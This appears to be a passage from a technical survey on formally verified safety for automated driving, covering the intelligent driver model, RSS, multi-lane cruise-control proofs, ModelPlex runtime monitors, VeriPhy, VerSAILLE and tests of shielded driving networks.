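Here a_max is the maximum acceleration, b_com a comfortable braking rate, v₀ the desired speed, s₀ the minimum gap, τ the time gap, and δ an exponent that is usually 4. On an open road, the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. The last term in the brackets slows it down when the gap g is short compared with the desired gap s*, which grows when the car is closing in on its leader.

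The model has no reaction time, so, as the textbook chapter points out, it resembles adaptive cruise control more than a human driver. The chapter calls this model accident-free too, and explains its braking as follows. Let k = v²/(2g) be the constant braking that would stop the car exactly at a stationary obstacle. Leaving aside the terms for ordinary driving, the model brakes at k²/b_com, where b_com is the comfortable braking rate. If k is below b_com, the car brakes more gently than k, and k rises as the obstacle gets closer. If k is above b_com, the car brakes harder than k, and k falls. In both cases k moves towards b_com, so a car that starts with emergency braking eases into a comfortable stop.

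This works only if the car can brake as hard as the equation requires. With ordinary parameters (a_max = 1.5 m/s², b_com = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 metres, τ = 1 second and v₀ = 33.3 m/s), the desired gap s* for a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped car is 2 + 30 + 260 = 292 metres.

| Gap to the stopped car | Constant braking that would be enough | Braking in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2.25 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
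| 100 m | 4.5 m/s² | 12.3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 9 m/s² | 50.6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 18 m/s² | 204 m/s² |

At 50 metres, the model brakes at about five times the acceleration of gravity. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from the start still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, and no controller could prevent the collision. The theorem of Prebet and colleagues excludes such starting states, whereas the intelligent driver model includes them and avoids the crash by braking harder than any car can.

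### A proof for unlimited brakes

In *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) prove by hand that the gap under the IDM never falls below a certain positive distance, as long as the leader does not reverse and the model's equations have a solution.

The proof considers the times when the follower is faster than the leader. The desired gap s* is then at least s₀, so the last term of the model slows the follower by at least a_max·s₀²/g². Let K be the sum of a_max and the leader's hardest braking. The rate at which the gap changes then has an acceleration of at least

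a_max·s₀²/g² − K.

The first term acts like a force that pushes the cars apart and grows without limit as the gap shrinks. As with two magnets that repel each other, closing the gap completely would take infinite energy, and the follower starts with a finite amount. If g₀ is the starting gap and the follower starts out faster, define

E = K·g₀ + a_max·s₀²/g₀ + (v − u)²/2.

The gap then always stays at or above the smaller of

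(E − √(E² − 4·a_max·K·s₀²))/(2K) and s₀·√(a_max/K).

For the car 50 metres from a stopped car, K is 1.5 and E is about 525, so the theorem guarantees a gap of 1.1 centimetres. If the follower starts no faster than the leader, the bound is the smaller of the starting gap and the second expression. Behind a leader that can brake at 8 m/s², the second expression is 79 centimetres.

This proof fails if braking is limited, because the force can then no longer grow as the gap shrinks. Albeaik and colleagues give the example of a follower that starts at 5 m/s, 1.5 metres behind a stationary leader that is about to pull away, and cannot brake harder than 1 m/s². The follower brakes the whole time but still passes through the leader and comes out in front. The equations still have a solution because they don't model contact.

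Traffic simulators commonly clip such extreme values. Albeaik and colleagues warn that a simulation with clipping may no longer correspond to any version of the model and may lose properties of the original. A theorem about the unclipped model is therefore no evidence for the clipped one, or for a real car, whose tyres limit how hard it can brake.

### Cars that reverse at infinite speed

The theorem assumes that a solution exists, but for some starting states the solution exists only briefly. If a stationary car's gap g to its leader is smaller than the minimum gap s₀, the equation gives the car a negative acceleration, a_max(1 − (s₀/g)²), so it reverses to restore the minimum gap. In an example from Albeaik and colleagues with a_max = 1 m/s² and s₀ = 2 metres, a car that starts 1.5 metres behind its leader backs away at first.

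With a starting gap of 1 metre, the car's speed falls to minus infinity after about 1.06 seconds. The term (v/v₀)^δ, which limits the speed of a car driving forwards, causes this. With δ = 4, the term has the same sign in reverse, so it makes a reversing car reverse faster. Once the car reverses faster than v₀, which is 1 m/s in this example, its reverse speed grows without limit.

A simulator can create such a starting state when a car changes lanes or joins from a slip road, though a driver would be unlikely to choose it. Albeaik and colleagues compare several fixes.

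The simplest fix is to treat any negative speed as zero when updating the car's position. The speed variable still falls below zero, and the car cannot move until that variable rises back above zero. In their simulations, the follower waits so long that the gap grows to about 8.5 metres, although the minimum gap is 2 metres. Capping the braking as well guarantees that a solution exists for all time, but it allows the follower to drive through the leader, as described above.

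Another repair fades out the braking term as the car's speed approaches zero. The car then never reverses, and Albeaik and colleagues prove a new lower bound on the gap. The proof requires the leader's speed to stay above a positive minimum, so it does not cover a leader that stops.

The repair with the strongest guarantee sets the acceleration to zero whenever the car is stationary and closer than s₀ to the leader. It keeps the original bound on the gap, provided the leader does not stop infinitely often. It also extends to any number of cars in a lane, because each car reacts only to the one ahead and the proof can take the pairs in order from the front. The model still puts no limit on how hard the follower can brake.

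These theorems hold a_max, s₀ and the other parameters constant, so a shield for a network that adjusts them must also limit the acceleration. It may then intervene even in calm traffic. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the parameters above give a steady gap of 54.8 metres. With b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and T = 1 second, coasting requires more than 63.75 metres, so the shield would make the car drop back. With T = 0.1 seconds, 36.75 metres would be enough, and the shield would not intervene. A longer time gap would also prevent the intervention. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* lists a τ of 1.5 seconds for cars, which gives a steady gap of about 80 metres.

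### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and blame

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision. The car cannot prevent every collision, since another driver may hit it while it waits at a traffic light. RSS therefore needs rules for deciding who is to blame.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rules start from the safe distance

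vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this expression is negative. A is the hardest acceleration of the rear car and T its reaction time. At or above this distance, both cars may accelerate and brake as they like within their physical limits. Below it, they owe each other a "proper response". The rear car must brake at b or harder, starting within T seconds, while the front car may do anything except brake harder than B. If they collide because the rear car did not brake, the rear car is to blame, however suddenly the front car stopped.

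When two cars meet head-on in a single lane, both must brake. The safe distance is the sum of what each car covers while it accelerates at A for T seconds and then brakes at b to a stop. Suppose both drive at 15 m/s, with A = 3 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 1 second. Each needs 48.9 metres, so the safe distance is 97.8 metres. If one were following the other at the same speed, with B = 8 m/s², 34.8 metres would be enough.

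*Slow Down, Move Over* proves in KeYmaera X that two cars following these rules never collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. The theorems state that the cars never pass through each other, without reference to blame. Responsibility enters only through what the model requires of each car. The head-on theorem assumes that both cars respond properly, so it doesn't guarantee safety for a careful driver who meets a careless one.

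Both theorems assume that the cars start at the full safe distance. They treat the two situations separately because they assume a car must stop completely and change gear before it can reverse. The machine-checked guarantee does not cover RSS's rules for sideways movement. A car can drift left and then right without stopping in between, so the proofs do not carry over directly to those rules.

Anyone copying the formula from the published paper should note that it prints the term AT²/2 as AT/2. The two versions agree for a reaction time of one second, but for two seconds and an A of 3 m/s², the printed formula gives a distance that is 4.5 metres too short.

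A separate line of work starts from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which obliges drivers to keep a safe distance but doesn't specify how long it is. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) derived lower bounds for this distance in Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant. They went through the possible orders of the two cars' stopping positions and identified those that rule out a collision. They then used the result to build a checker, also proved correct, that can determine whether a car kept a safe distance, for instance in a liability dispute. Their theorem covers two cars braking to a stop, not a controller that makes a new decision in every cycle, so on its own it does not show that a car will keep a safe distance throughout a trip.

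### Many cars and many lanes

In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that a motorway with any number of cars and lanes stays free of collisions if every car obeys one rule. At each update, a car has up to three options:

- It may always brake at b or harder.
- It may choose any acceleration up to A if the gap exceeds the safe distance.
- It may stay where it is if it has already stopped.

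Loos and colleagues' safe distance is the RSS distance in another form, and it predates RSS by six years. They first prove the rule safe for one follower and one leader. The invariant is the braking condition from the car-following proof.

In a lane full of cars, the rule prevents dangerous delays from adding up as cars brake one after another, because each car's gap already allows for a leader that brakes at B without warning. It also prevents a car from being caught between a leader that slows down and a follower that speeds up. The follower must obey the rule too, so no car ever needs to speed up to stay safe. This is the main difference from the theorem of Prebet and colleagues for a car behind, where the follower has no duty to brake.

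Loos and colleagues also show that each car is safe with respect to all the cars ahead of it. Suppose car 1 follows car 2, and car 2 follows car 3. If car 1 brakes at b, it stops short of the earliest point where car 2 could stop, which is where car 2's hardest braking would leave it. Even with its weakest braking, car 2 stops short of car 3. Car 1 therefore has room to stop behind car 3 as well, and the same argument applies to every car farther ahead in the lane.

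To state this for any number of cars, Loos and colleagues use an extension of differential dynamic logic that can refer to "every car i". Their model of a lane is the loop

`( delete* ; create* ; ctrl ; dyn )*`

First, cars may enter or leave the lane, then every car chooses an acceleration, and then all of them move for at most T seconds. A car changes lanes by appearing in the new lane and then disappearing from the old one, and between those two steps it counts as being in both.

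The model lets a car enter a lane only if it satisfies the braking condition behind its new leader and its new follower satisfies the same condition behind it. If the cars already in the lane had to make room instead, the one ahead would speed up and the one behind would slow down. A car with one car merging in front of it and another merging behind it would then have to do both at once. If the entering car, its leader and its follower all travel at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the entering car needs slightly more than 33.75 metres of free road both ahead and behind.

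That figure depends on the order of steps in the loop. Every car chooses a new acceleration immediately after a car enters, so the new follower can start braking at once. On a real road, the follower may not detect the new car until its next update. If it coasts for one second before braking, it needs another 30 metres. Loos and colleagues acknowledge that all cars in their model receive updates at the same moment, and they leave time synchronisation and asynchronous sensors to future work.

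They also assume that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly, that the lanes are straight, and that each car receives accurate data and knows which car is directly ahead. The same b and B apply to every car on the road, so the car with the weakest brakes determines the gap that all cars must keep.

Cars that exchange data by radio sometimes miss a message. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers*, studied how long a car should be prepared to wait for an update. A longer limit on this wait makes it more likely that a message arrives in time, but lowers the acceleration the car may safely choose.

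The two-car theorem has the strongest support because Loos and colleagues proved it in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and published the proof file. For the case of many cars and lanes, the 2011 paper refers to formal proofs in a technical report's appendix and does not mention KeYmaera. In an abstract published by the Krell Institute, Loos describes the result for an arbitrary number of cars as the first "mechanized" verification of its kind.

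The proof for many cars relies only on the two-car system being safe, not on the details of its controller. Engineers who replace the controller therefore need to redo only the two-car proof. This would also work for a learned controller behind a shield, as long as every other car on the road obeys the same rule.

### The assumptions compared

The table lists what each proof assumes. The intelligent driver model column refers to the version that keeps a stopped car still when it is too close to its leader. Prebet and colleagues' theorem for a car behind a leader makes nearly the same assumptions as the RSS theorem, but requires only the braking condition at the start.

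| | Gipps | Intelligent driver model | RSS, same direction | Cruise control of Loos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Hand proof | Hand proof | Proof in KeYmaera X | Proof in KeYmaera for two cars, formal proof for more |
| Number of cars | Two | Any number in a line | Two | Any number |
| Lanes | One | One | One | Any number, all straight |
| Who must obey the rule | The follower | Every follower | The follower | Every car |
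| Follower's braking | At least b | Unlimited | At least b | At least b |
| Leader's braking | No harder than the follower's estimate B | Any finite rate | At most B | At most B |
| Delay | T, with T/2 in reserve | None | At most T | At most T, with all cars updating together |
| Sensing | Exact gap and speeds | Exact and continuous | Exact at each update | Exact at each update, including which car is ahead |
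| Starting states | The safe-speed inequality holds | Any gap above zero | The gap is at least the RSS distance | Every car meets the braking condition |

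## Checking at runtime that the proof still applies

All these proofs are about models, and every model deviates from the real world. Parts fail, sensors are inexact, and the designer may have simplified the physics or assumed too much about other drivers to make the proof feasible. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore checks, during each drive, whether the car and its surroundings are behaving as the model allows. As long as they are, the safety theorem covers that drive.

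### From a hybrid program to a formula

A controller written as a hybrid program cannot run in a car, because it only says "choose any value that passes the test". ModelPlex turns it into an arithmetic formula that relates the values before a decision to the values after it. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, show the result for a robot in a corridor. The robot is at distance d from an obstacle, its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least every T seconds:

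`( (?(d ≥ TV) ; v := * ; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)) ∪ v := 0 ) ; t := 0`

The robot may drive at any speed up to V if the obstacle is at least TV away, and it may always stop. Suppose an unverified controller proposes a speed v⁺, where the plus sign marks a value after the decision. The proposal fits the model if at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. This condition is a diamond formula, and ModelPlex needs it as well as the safety theorem, which is a box formula.

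The diamond formula still contains the loop and the differential equation, and ModelPlex removes them in stages. One pass through the loop is enough to explain one decision, so the loop can go. The decision comes before the motion, so it is enough that the controller part can produce the new values and that the motion may start from them. ModelPlex then works through the controller statement by statement. A test becomes a condition, ∪ becomes "or", and `v := *` becomes the question of whether some value fits, which the proposed v⁺ answers. What remains is

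((d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0) and t⁺ = 0 and d⁺ = d,

together with the requirement that T and V are not negative. A computer can evaluate this with a few comparisons. The condition d⁺ = d stops a controller from passing the check by overwriting the measured distance.

None of these steps weakens the condition, so the formula may reject a decision that the model allows, but it never accepts one that the model forbids. KeYmaera X proves this for each formula it generates. An earlier version of ModelPlex produced long, repetitive formulas. Unverified software shortened them, so someone had to verify them again. The 2016 version shortens and verifies them inside the prover.

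If V is 2 m/s and T is half a second, the robot may choose any speed up to 2 m/s when it is at least 1 metre from the obstacle. At 0.8 metres, the formula allows only a stop. A speed of 1 m/s would be safe there, since the robot would move at most 0.5 metres before its next decision, but this envelope uses the top speed rather than the chosen one. A rejected action may therefore be harmless, even though the proof does not cover it.

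For a car following a leader, the corresponding formula requires that the proposed acceleration a⁺ either pass the three-case test derived earlier or amount to braking at b or more. It also requires the controller to record the time of its decision and leave the measured gap and speeds unchanged.

### The controller monitor and the model monitor

The formula above is a *controller monitor*. If it accepts an action, that action is one of those proved safe, and the car stays safe until the next decision as long as the world behaves as the model assumes. If it rejects an action, the car has not yet carried it out, so the shield can still use the fallback.

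A *model monitor*, which Bohrer and colleagues call a plant monitor, checks whether the model allows the change between two successive sets of sensor readings in the time that passed between them. For the robot, it tests whether the measured motion is consistent with the top speed. It needs some tolerance because a differential equation predicts a single exact path, and real sensor readings always deviate from it slightly.

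Suppose the ego car holds a speed of 30 m/s, 90 metres behind a leader travelling at 25 m/s. The model assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and accelerates at no more than 3 m/s². In one second the leader travels between 21 and 26.5 metres and the ego car travels 30, so the new gap must be between 81 and 86.5 metres. If the sensor reads 78 metres, something has happened that the model excludes. Another car may have cut in, the leader may have better brakes than assumed, the ego car may not have held its speed, or the sensor may be wrong, and the monitor cannot distinguish between these causes.

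When a model monitor accepts, it shows only that the readings so far fit the model. The assumption that leaders brake at no more than 8 m/s² fits every reading until a leader brakes at 9 m/s². The monitor also has no data from between the readings. A leader that brakes at 12 m/s² for half a second and holds its speed for the other half loses 6 m/s, the same as if it had braked at a permitted 6 m/s² for the whole second. Mitsch and Platzer point out that checks at the sample points are enough only if the designer can bound how far the real motion may deviate from the model.

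### What VeriPhy adds

Even a correct formula can fail as software. Somebody has to write the program that evaluates it, the program calculates with rounded numbers, and a compiler translates it into machine code. VeriPhy automates these steps and backs them with proofs. It takes the model, its safety proof and the invariant, and generates a program that first checks the starting conditions and then repeats this cycle:

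1. Run the unverified controller and take its proposal.
2. Keep the proposal if the controller monitor accepts it, and otherwise choose the fallback.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Read the sensors and evaluate the model monitor, signalling an error if it rejects.
5. Store the readings for the next cycle.

The safety proof is about real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. VeriPhy therefore represents each number by an interval that is certain to contain it. If the robot's distance lies between 0.9999 and 1.0001 metres and the test requires at least 1 metre, the comparison has no definite answer. The program can then stop the robot, because stopping is the fallback and is allowed in every state.

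The generated program is in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The safety proof is in KeYmaera X, the proof connecting real arithmetic with interval arithmetic is in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and the proof covering compilation is in a third prover, HOL4. Bohrer and colleagues also had KeYmaera X export its proofs to a separate checker, which they verified in Isabelle/HOL. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on an ordinary commercial robot.

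Users still have to trust the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines of code), a handwritten parser, and the procedure that solves the arithmetic. They must also trust that the unverified controller cannot write to the verified program's memory. Otherwise, a software fault in a neural network running on the same computer could alter the measured gap or the accepted command. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work rebuilt the method on constructive hybrid games to make it more robust and extend it to more kinds of model.

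### When the model monitor rejects

When the controller monitor rejects an action, the shield has a replacement that has been proved safe. It may not have one when the model monitor rejects the readings, because the proof that braking at b prevents a crash relies on the same assumptions that those readings contradict.

Suppose the ego car travels at 30 m/s, 51 metres behind a leader at 25 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap is just above the 50.9 metres that the braking condition requires. The leader now brakes at 10 m/s² and stops after 31.25 metres. Even if the ego car starts to brake at 5 m/s² at the same instant, it needs 90 metres to stop and has only 82.25, so it hits the stationary leader at almost 9 m/s. The model monitor correctly rejects the next reading of the leader's speed, but the ego car is already using the fallback, and the proof contains no better one.

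A car whose brakes happen to deliver 5.5 m/s² would stop in time. Braking as hard as the road permits is therefore sensible, though it isn't guaranteed to work. Mitsch and Platzer state that the fallback is provably safe only if the deviation between the real system and the model has a known bound. If the deviation could be arbitrarily large, no method can guarantee safety. Without a bound, the monitors still detect deviations at the sample points, and the fail-safe action is an early attempt to reduce the damage.

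A designer can get a warning while the proof still holds by using stricter limits in the monitor than in the proof. In this example, the proof could assume that leaders brake at up to 10 m/s², while the monitor raises an alarm at 8. The car must then keep a longer gap on every trip, because the braking condition requires 58.75 metres instead of 50.9.

### Errors in the measured gap and speeds

The proof still applies when measurement error is bounded, provided the shield runs its test with the worst values the readings allow. Suppose the gap reading may be wrong by 1 metre, the ego car's speed by 0.5 m/s and the leader's speed by 1 m/s. If the measured speeds are 30 m/s for the ego car and 25 m/s for the leader, the shield must calculate as if the ego car were travelling at 30.5 m/s, the leader were travelling at 24 m/s, and the gap were 1 metre shorter than measured. For a T of one second,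 the measured gap must exceed the following values.

| Acceleration for one second | With exact readings | With these errors |
|---|---|---|
| −5 m/s² (braking at b) | 50.9 m | 58.0 m |
| 0 (coasting) | 80.9 m | 88.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 101.3 m | 109.2 m |

The gap sensor accounts for only 1 of the 7.1 metres added in the first row. The error in the ego car's speed adds 3.0 metres and the error in the leader's speed adds 3.1, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At this speed, a better speed sensor would help more than a better distance sensor. At a measured gap of 85 metres, the upper limit on acceleration falls from 0.62 to −0.54 m/s², so the car has to brake gently when it could otherwise have sped up.

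Without the margin, the shield would let the ego car coast at a measured gap of 81 metres. The true gap could be 80 metres, with the ego car travelling at 30.5 m/s and the leader at 24 m/s. If the leader started braking at 8 m/s² at that moment, the ego car would coast for a second, brake at 5 m/s² and hit the stationary leader at almost 9 m/s.

The margin does not have to grow during the trip, because the true gap and speeds still satisfy the invariant at the next decision whether the test succeeds or fails. If the test succeeds with the worst values, it would also succeed with the true ones. If it fails, the car brakes, which is allowed regardless of the sensor readings. Noise without a firm upper bound needs an error probability like the one Feng and colleagues attach to their estimates.

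### Quantities that no sensor measures

The test also contains b and B, which no sensor measures. Braking at 2 m/s² all morning is little evidence that a car can reach 5 m/s² on the next stretch of road. The leader's hardest braking is even more difficult to determine. The model monitor can refute a value for b or B only once one of the cars brakes hard enough, and by then the following car may be too close to avoid a collision.

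Some quantities can be calculated from others, but the errors grow. Suppose a car has only a distance sensor and calculates the leader's speed from the change in the gap. If each reading may be wrong by 1 metre, two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart can give a speed that is wrong by 20 m/s. Taking the readings a full second apart reduces this error to 2 m/s, but gives the average speed over that second. If the leader has been braking at 8 m/s² throughout, its current speed is 4 m/s below that average. Radar avoids the problem because it can measure the closing speed directly.

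### Delay in computing the output

In the car-following model, the controller measures, decides and acts at a single instant. A real controller needs time to compute, and the car meanwhile continues with its previous action, so every new action, including the fallback, takes effect late.

If the computation takes 0.1 seconds, a car coasting at 30 m/s covers another 3 metres before a command to brake takes effect, so the braking condition requires 53.9 metres instead of 50.9. If the car was accelerating at 3 m/s², the delay adds 4.8 metres, because the car also gains speed. The test must therefore account for the old action during the delay and the new one during the following cycle. The designer also needs a firm upper limit on the delay, with a timer that triggers the fallback if the network has not produced an output within that limit.

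A small network on dedicated hardware adds almost no delay. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, compiled a cruise-control network with 256 neurons for a programmable chip, where one evaluation takes 567 clock cycles. At 100 megahertz, that is less than 6 millionths of a second, in which a car at 30 m/s moves about a sixth of a millimetre. Recognising the leader in a camera image would take additional time.

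### Rounding and imprecise brakes

A runtime shield checks the network's actual output, so rounding inside the network cannot cause it to approve an unsafe command. But errors that arise after the check can still lead to unsafe behavior. The motor or brakes may not deliver exactly what the shield approved, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert show that some envelopes with a valid safety proof cannot tolerate any such error.

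In a simple example, a robot can drive only towards a wall, at any speed v ≥ 0 that leaves it short of the wall at the end of the cycle. At the wall, the only allowed speed is zero, so the robot hits the wall if the motor delivers slightly more. A larger safety distance only delays the collision, because the same small error uses it up over many cycles. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem. If the error is at most 0.25 m/s, the robot can command −0.25 m/s at the wall and will then stand still or back away.

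To test for this flaw, they treat control as a game. One player chooses an allowed action, and then the opponent adds an error within fixed bounds and chooses how the environment behaves. The envelope is *robust* if the first player can always keep the system safe. A search over all states and errors reduces to real arithmetic, so a computer can check a sufficient condition for robustness.

An earlier cruise-control envelope failed this analysis because it let the car get so close that only full braking would prevent a crash, and it assumed the car would brake at exactly that rate. For example, a car that needs 5 m/s² to stop from 30 m/s in 90 metres takes 91.8 metres if it gets only 4.9. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope and proved the new version both safe and robust. The theorem of Prebet and colleagues requires only braking of b *or more*, so a shield can compensate for weak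 brakes by commanding more than b. If the brakes may fall short of a command by up to 0.5 m/s², the shield can command 5.5 and the proof still applies with b = 5, provided the car can brake at 5.5 m/s².

### A vehicle that changes after the proof

Brakes wear, loads vary, and manufacturers replace parts. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested what happens when the shield keeps its old parameters. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its shield kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, F its maximum braking force and v its speed towards the obstacle.

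The vehicle started with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, which gives a braking distance of 1 metre at 2 m/s. Increasing the mass to 1.6 raises the distance to 1.6 metres, and reducing the braking force to 0.5 at the original mass raises it to 4 metres. An outdated shield, which still uses the original values, calculates 1 metre in both cases. Stolz and colleagues varied the mass, the braking force and the accelerating force, and ran five trained controllers for 100 episodes each at every setting. With the outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the mass was greater than the shield assumed. When the shield had the correct parameters, no collisions occurred at any setting.

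Safety depended on updating the shield, which intervened more often when the brakes were weaker. Retraining the controller, either further or from scratch, affected only performance. It improved the results at higher accelerating forces but made little difference in many other settings.

Their remedy is to store the shield alongside the engineering models of the vehicle and link them by rules. When an engineer enters a new mass, a rule recalculates the shield's parameters. This works for changes that somebody records. If a brake pad wears down unnoticed, nobody updates the models, so the shield's parameters stay the same. A model monitor could detect the wear when the car slows less than commanded, but only if the car brakes hard enough to reveal the difference. The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues would not correct the error, because it replaces a bound only with a tighter one and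 relies on the original bounds being true.

The simulation had no noise, and the updated shield received the exact new parameters. In a real car, the update would need a cautious estimate of those parameters. It should also take effect before the trip, because a car already following at the old minimum distance may be outside the new invariant.

### False sensor data

Margins cover errors of known size, but a radar that loses the leader or reports a bridge as a car can be wrong by any amount. The model monitor catches such an error if the false readings are physically impossible. Suppose the gap reading freezes at 90 metres while the ego car travels at 30 m/s and the leader at 25 m/s. The gap should shrink by at least 3.5 metres in the next second, so the monitor rejects the frozen value at once.

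If the readings freeze while both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the monitor will not flag a problem, even if the leader then brakes to a standstill. A constant gap of 90 metres and a constant leader speed of 30 m/s are consistent with normal driving.

Accidental faults produce such consistent readings only by chance, but an attacker can produce them deliberately. Adding 20 metres to the gap reading all at once triggers the monitor. If the attacker instead adds half a metre each second, and raises the reported leader speed by half a metre per second to match, the gap reading is 20 metres too high after 40 seconds and the readings have agreed with each other throughout. The theorem is still true, but the shield is now applying its test to false readings, so it lets the car coast at a reported gap of 81 metres when the true gap is 61.

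Defence requires data that the attacker does not control, such as images from a camera alongside the radar. If the two sensors disagree, the shield can use the shorter gap. This protects against a falsely long gap, but it lets an attacker who controls either sensor force the car to brake by reporting an obstacle that does not exist. Such braking satisfies the theorem for the car ahead but may endanger the cars behind.

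### What monitoring found in Autoware

Most published work on ModelPlex monitors for cars used simple simulators. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* applied ModelPlex to a complete open-source driving system. The paper covers the component that computes steering and acceleration commands to follow a planned path. Its model describes how the car approaches a single target point on the path. The controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions, and the monitor checks those conditions.

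The study proves two theorems in KeYmaera X. The safety theorem is that the car stays within a narrow band around an arc to the target, and that if it comes within ε of the target, its speed lies in the intended range. The liveness theorem is that as long as the car is moving and the target lies ahead, some sequence of allowed accelerations brings it to the target. Neither theorem covers other vehicles, and the study leaves collision avoidance to future work.

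The monitor, written by hand in the style of ModelPlex, checked recorded data after the drives. The data came from 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each run in both a simple simulator and AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine. A script split the recordings into about 2,000 to 2,800 segments per simulator, each leading from one position to a target point. The table shows the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

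| Outcome of a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Some condition violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Some condition violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

At every tolerance tested, the car reached the target in all stretches where the monitor found no violation. This is evidence about Autoware's behavior, because the liveness theorem guarantees only that suitable accelerations exist, not that Autoware will choose them. The result excludes 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings, and stretches whose data did not cover the whole way to the target.

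With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share of stretches that met all conditions and reached the target fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. According to the study, Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and its planned speed to within about 0.8 m/s. Such figures are useful for a shield because a small speed error changes the stopping distance. If a planner bases its safety check on the planned speed of 30 m/s but the car is travelling at 30.8 m/s, the car needs 4.9 more metres to stop at 5 m/s².

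The recordings also contradicted some assumptions. The settings limited acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction and the model allowed 1.5 m/s², but values up to 2.5 m/s² occurred. The study set T to 0.03 seconds, the longest cycle observed, although the software permits cycles of up to 0.06 seconds. An online shield would have to set T to 0.06 seconds or enforce a 0.03-second limit on cycles.

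### Proving in advance that the monitor will never reject

A runtime monitor checks one decision at a time. With VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues prove before the first drive that a particular network satisfies the controller monitor in every state x of the invariant J:

J(x) → monitor(x, network(x)).

The whole system is then safe by the same induction as for the envelope, since the network outputs only actions that the envelope allows. To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues construct a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network and prove that the program stays within the envelope. The proof can ignore states outside J because the envelope's safety guarantee does not cover them.

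A program searches for a state in J where the network's output violates the monitor. If none exists, the proof is complete. Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, divide the possible inputs into regions and run a verifier on each region. Because the lines are approximate, the verifier may report violations that do not exist. But a network built from linear pieces is linear in a small enough region, and an exact check there can separate real violations from false ones.

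For a cruise control behind a leader with constant speed, this took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. A harder test used eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, two networks were safe. Each of the other six gave unsafe advice in thousands of regions, up to 49,428 for a single network. In one case, the network advises a climb and then a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues also found an airship controller that performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space under unlikely gusts of wind.

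A complete list of unsafe regions is useful even when the proof fails, because engineers can retrain the network on those regions or switch to a fallback there. But the largest networks verified in this work had 270 neurons, and every retrained network needs a new proof.

The offline proof also assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert extend it to networks with rounding errors by requiring that the monitor still accepts every output after the largest permitted error. For their cruise-control network, the revised envelope allowed an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. Verification took 9.3 minutes instead of 2, and generating a version of the network with suitably limited rounding took another hour and a half. Networks that choose between braking, coasting and accelerating are more sensitive to rounding errors, because a tiny error can change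 the choice when two options score almost equally. The proof must then show that both choices are safe wherever the error could swap them. It succeeded for one such network with an error tolerance of 0.01.

VerSAILLE makes the controller monitor unnecessary, but not the model monitor. A verified network's safety still depends on assumptions about the brakes, the car ahead and the sensor readings, and only data from the actual drive can reveal that one of these assumptions was wrong. Prebet and colleagues used VerSAILLE on networks trained for motorway driving, and the next section describes the results.

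## What tests of shielded driving networks found

The 2025 ABZ case study gave research groups the same motorway, simulator and set of trained networks, so their results are easier to compare than most. Leuschel and co-workers wrote the specification and chose highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. A network controls one car and, in the standard setting, makes one decision per second. It receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four cars ahead within 200 metres.

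Prebet and colleagues studied the single-lane version. Every car is 5 metres long, has a top speed of 40 m/s, and accelerates or brakes at no more than 5 m/s². The network chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

They tested their first network in two settings. In the default setting, the intelligent driver model controls the leader, and the ego car always brakes at the full 5 m/s². In the braking setting, the leader makes an emergency stop, and the ego car brakes only at its guaranteed rate b. The study uses 3 and 5 m/s² for b and gives 5 for the second network, so the first network's tests presumably used 3.

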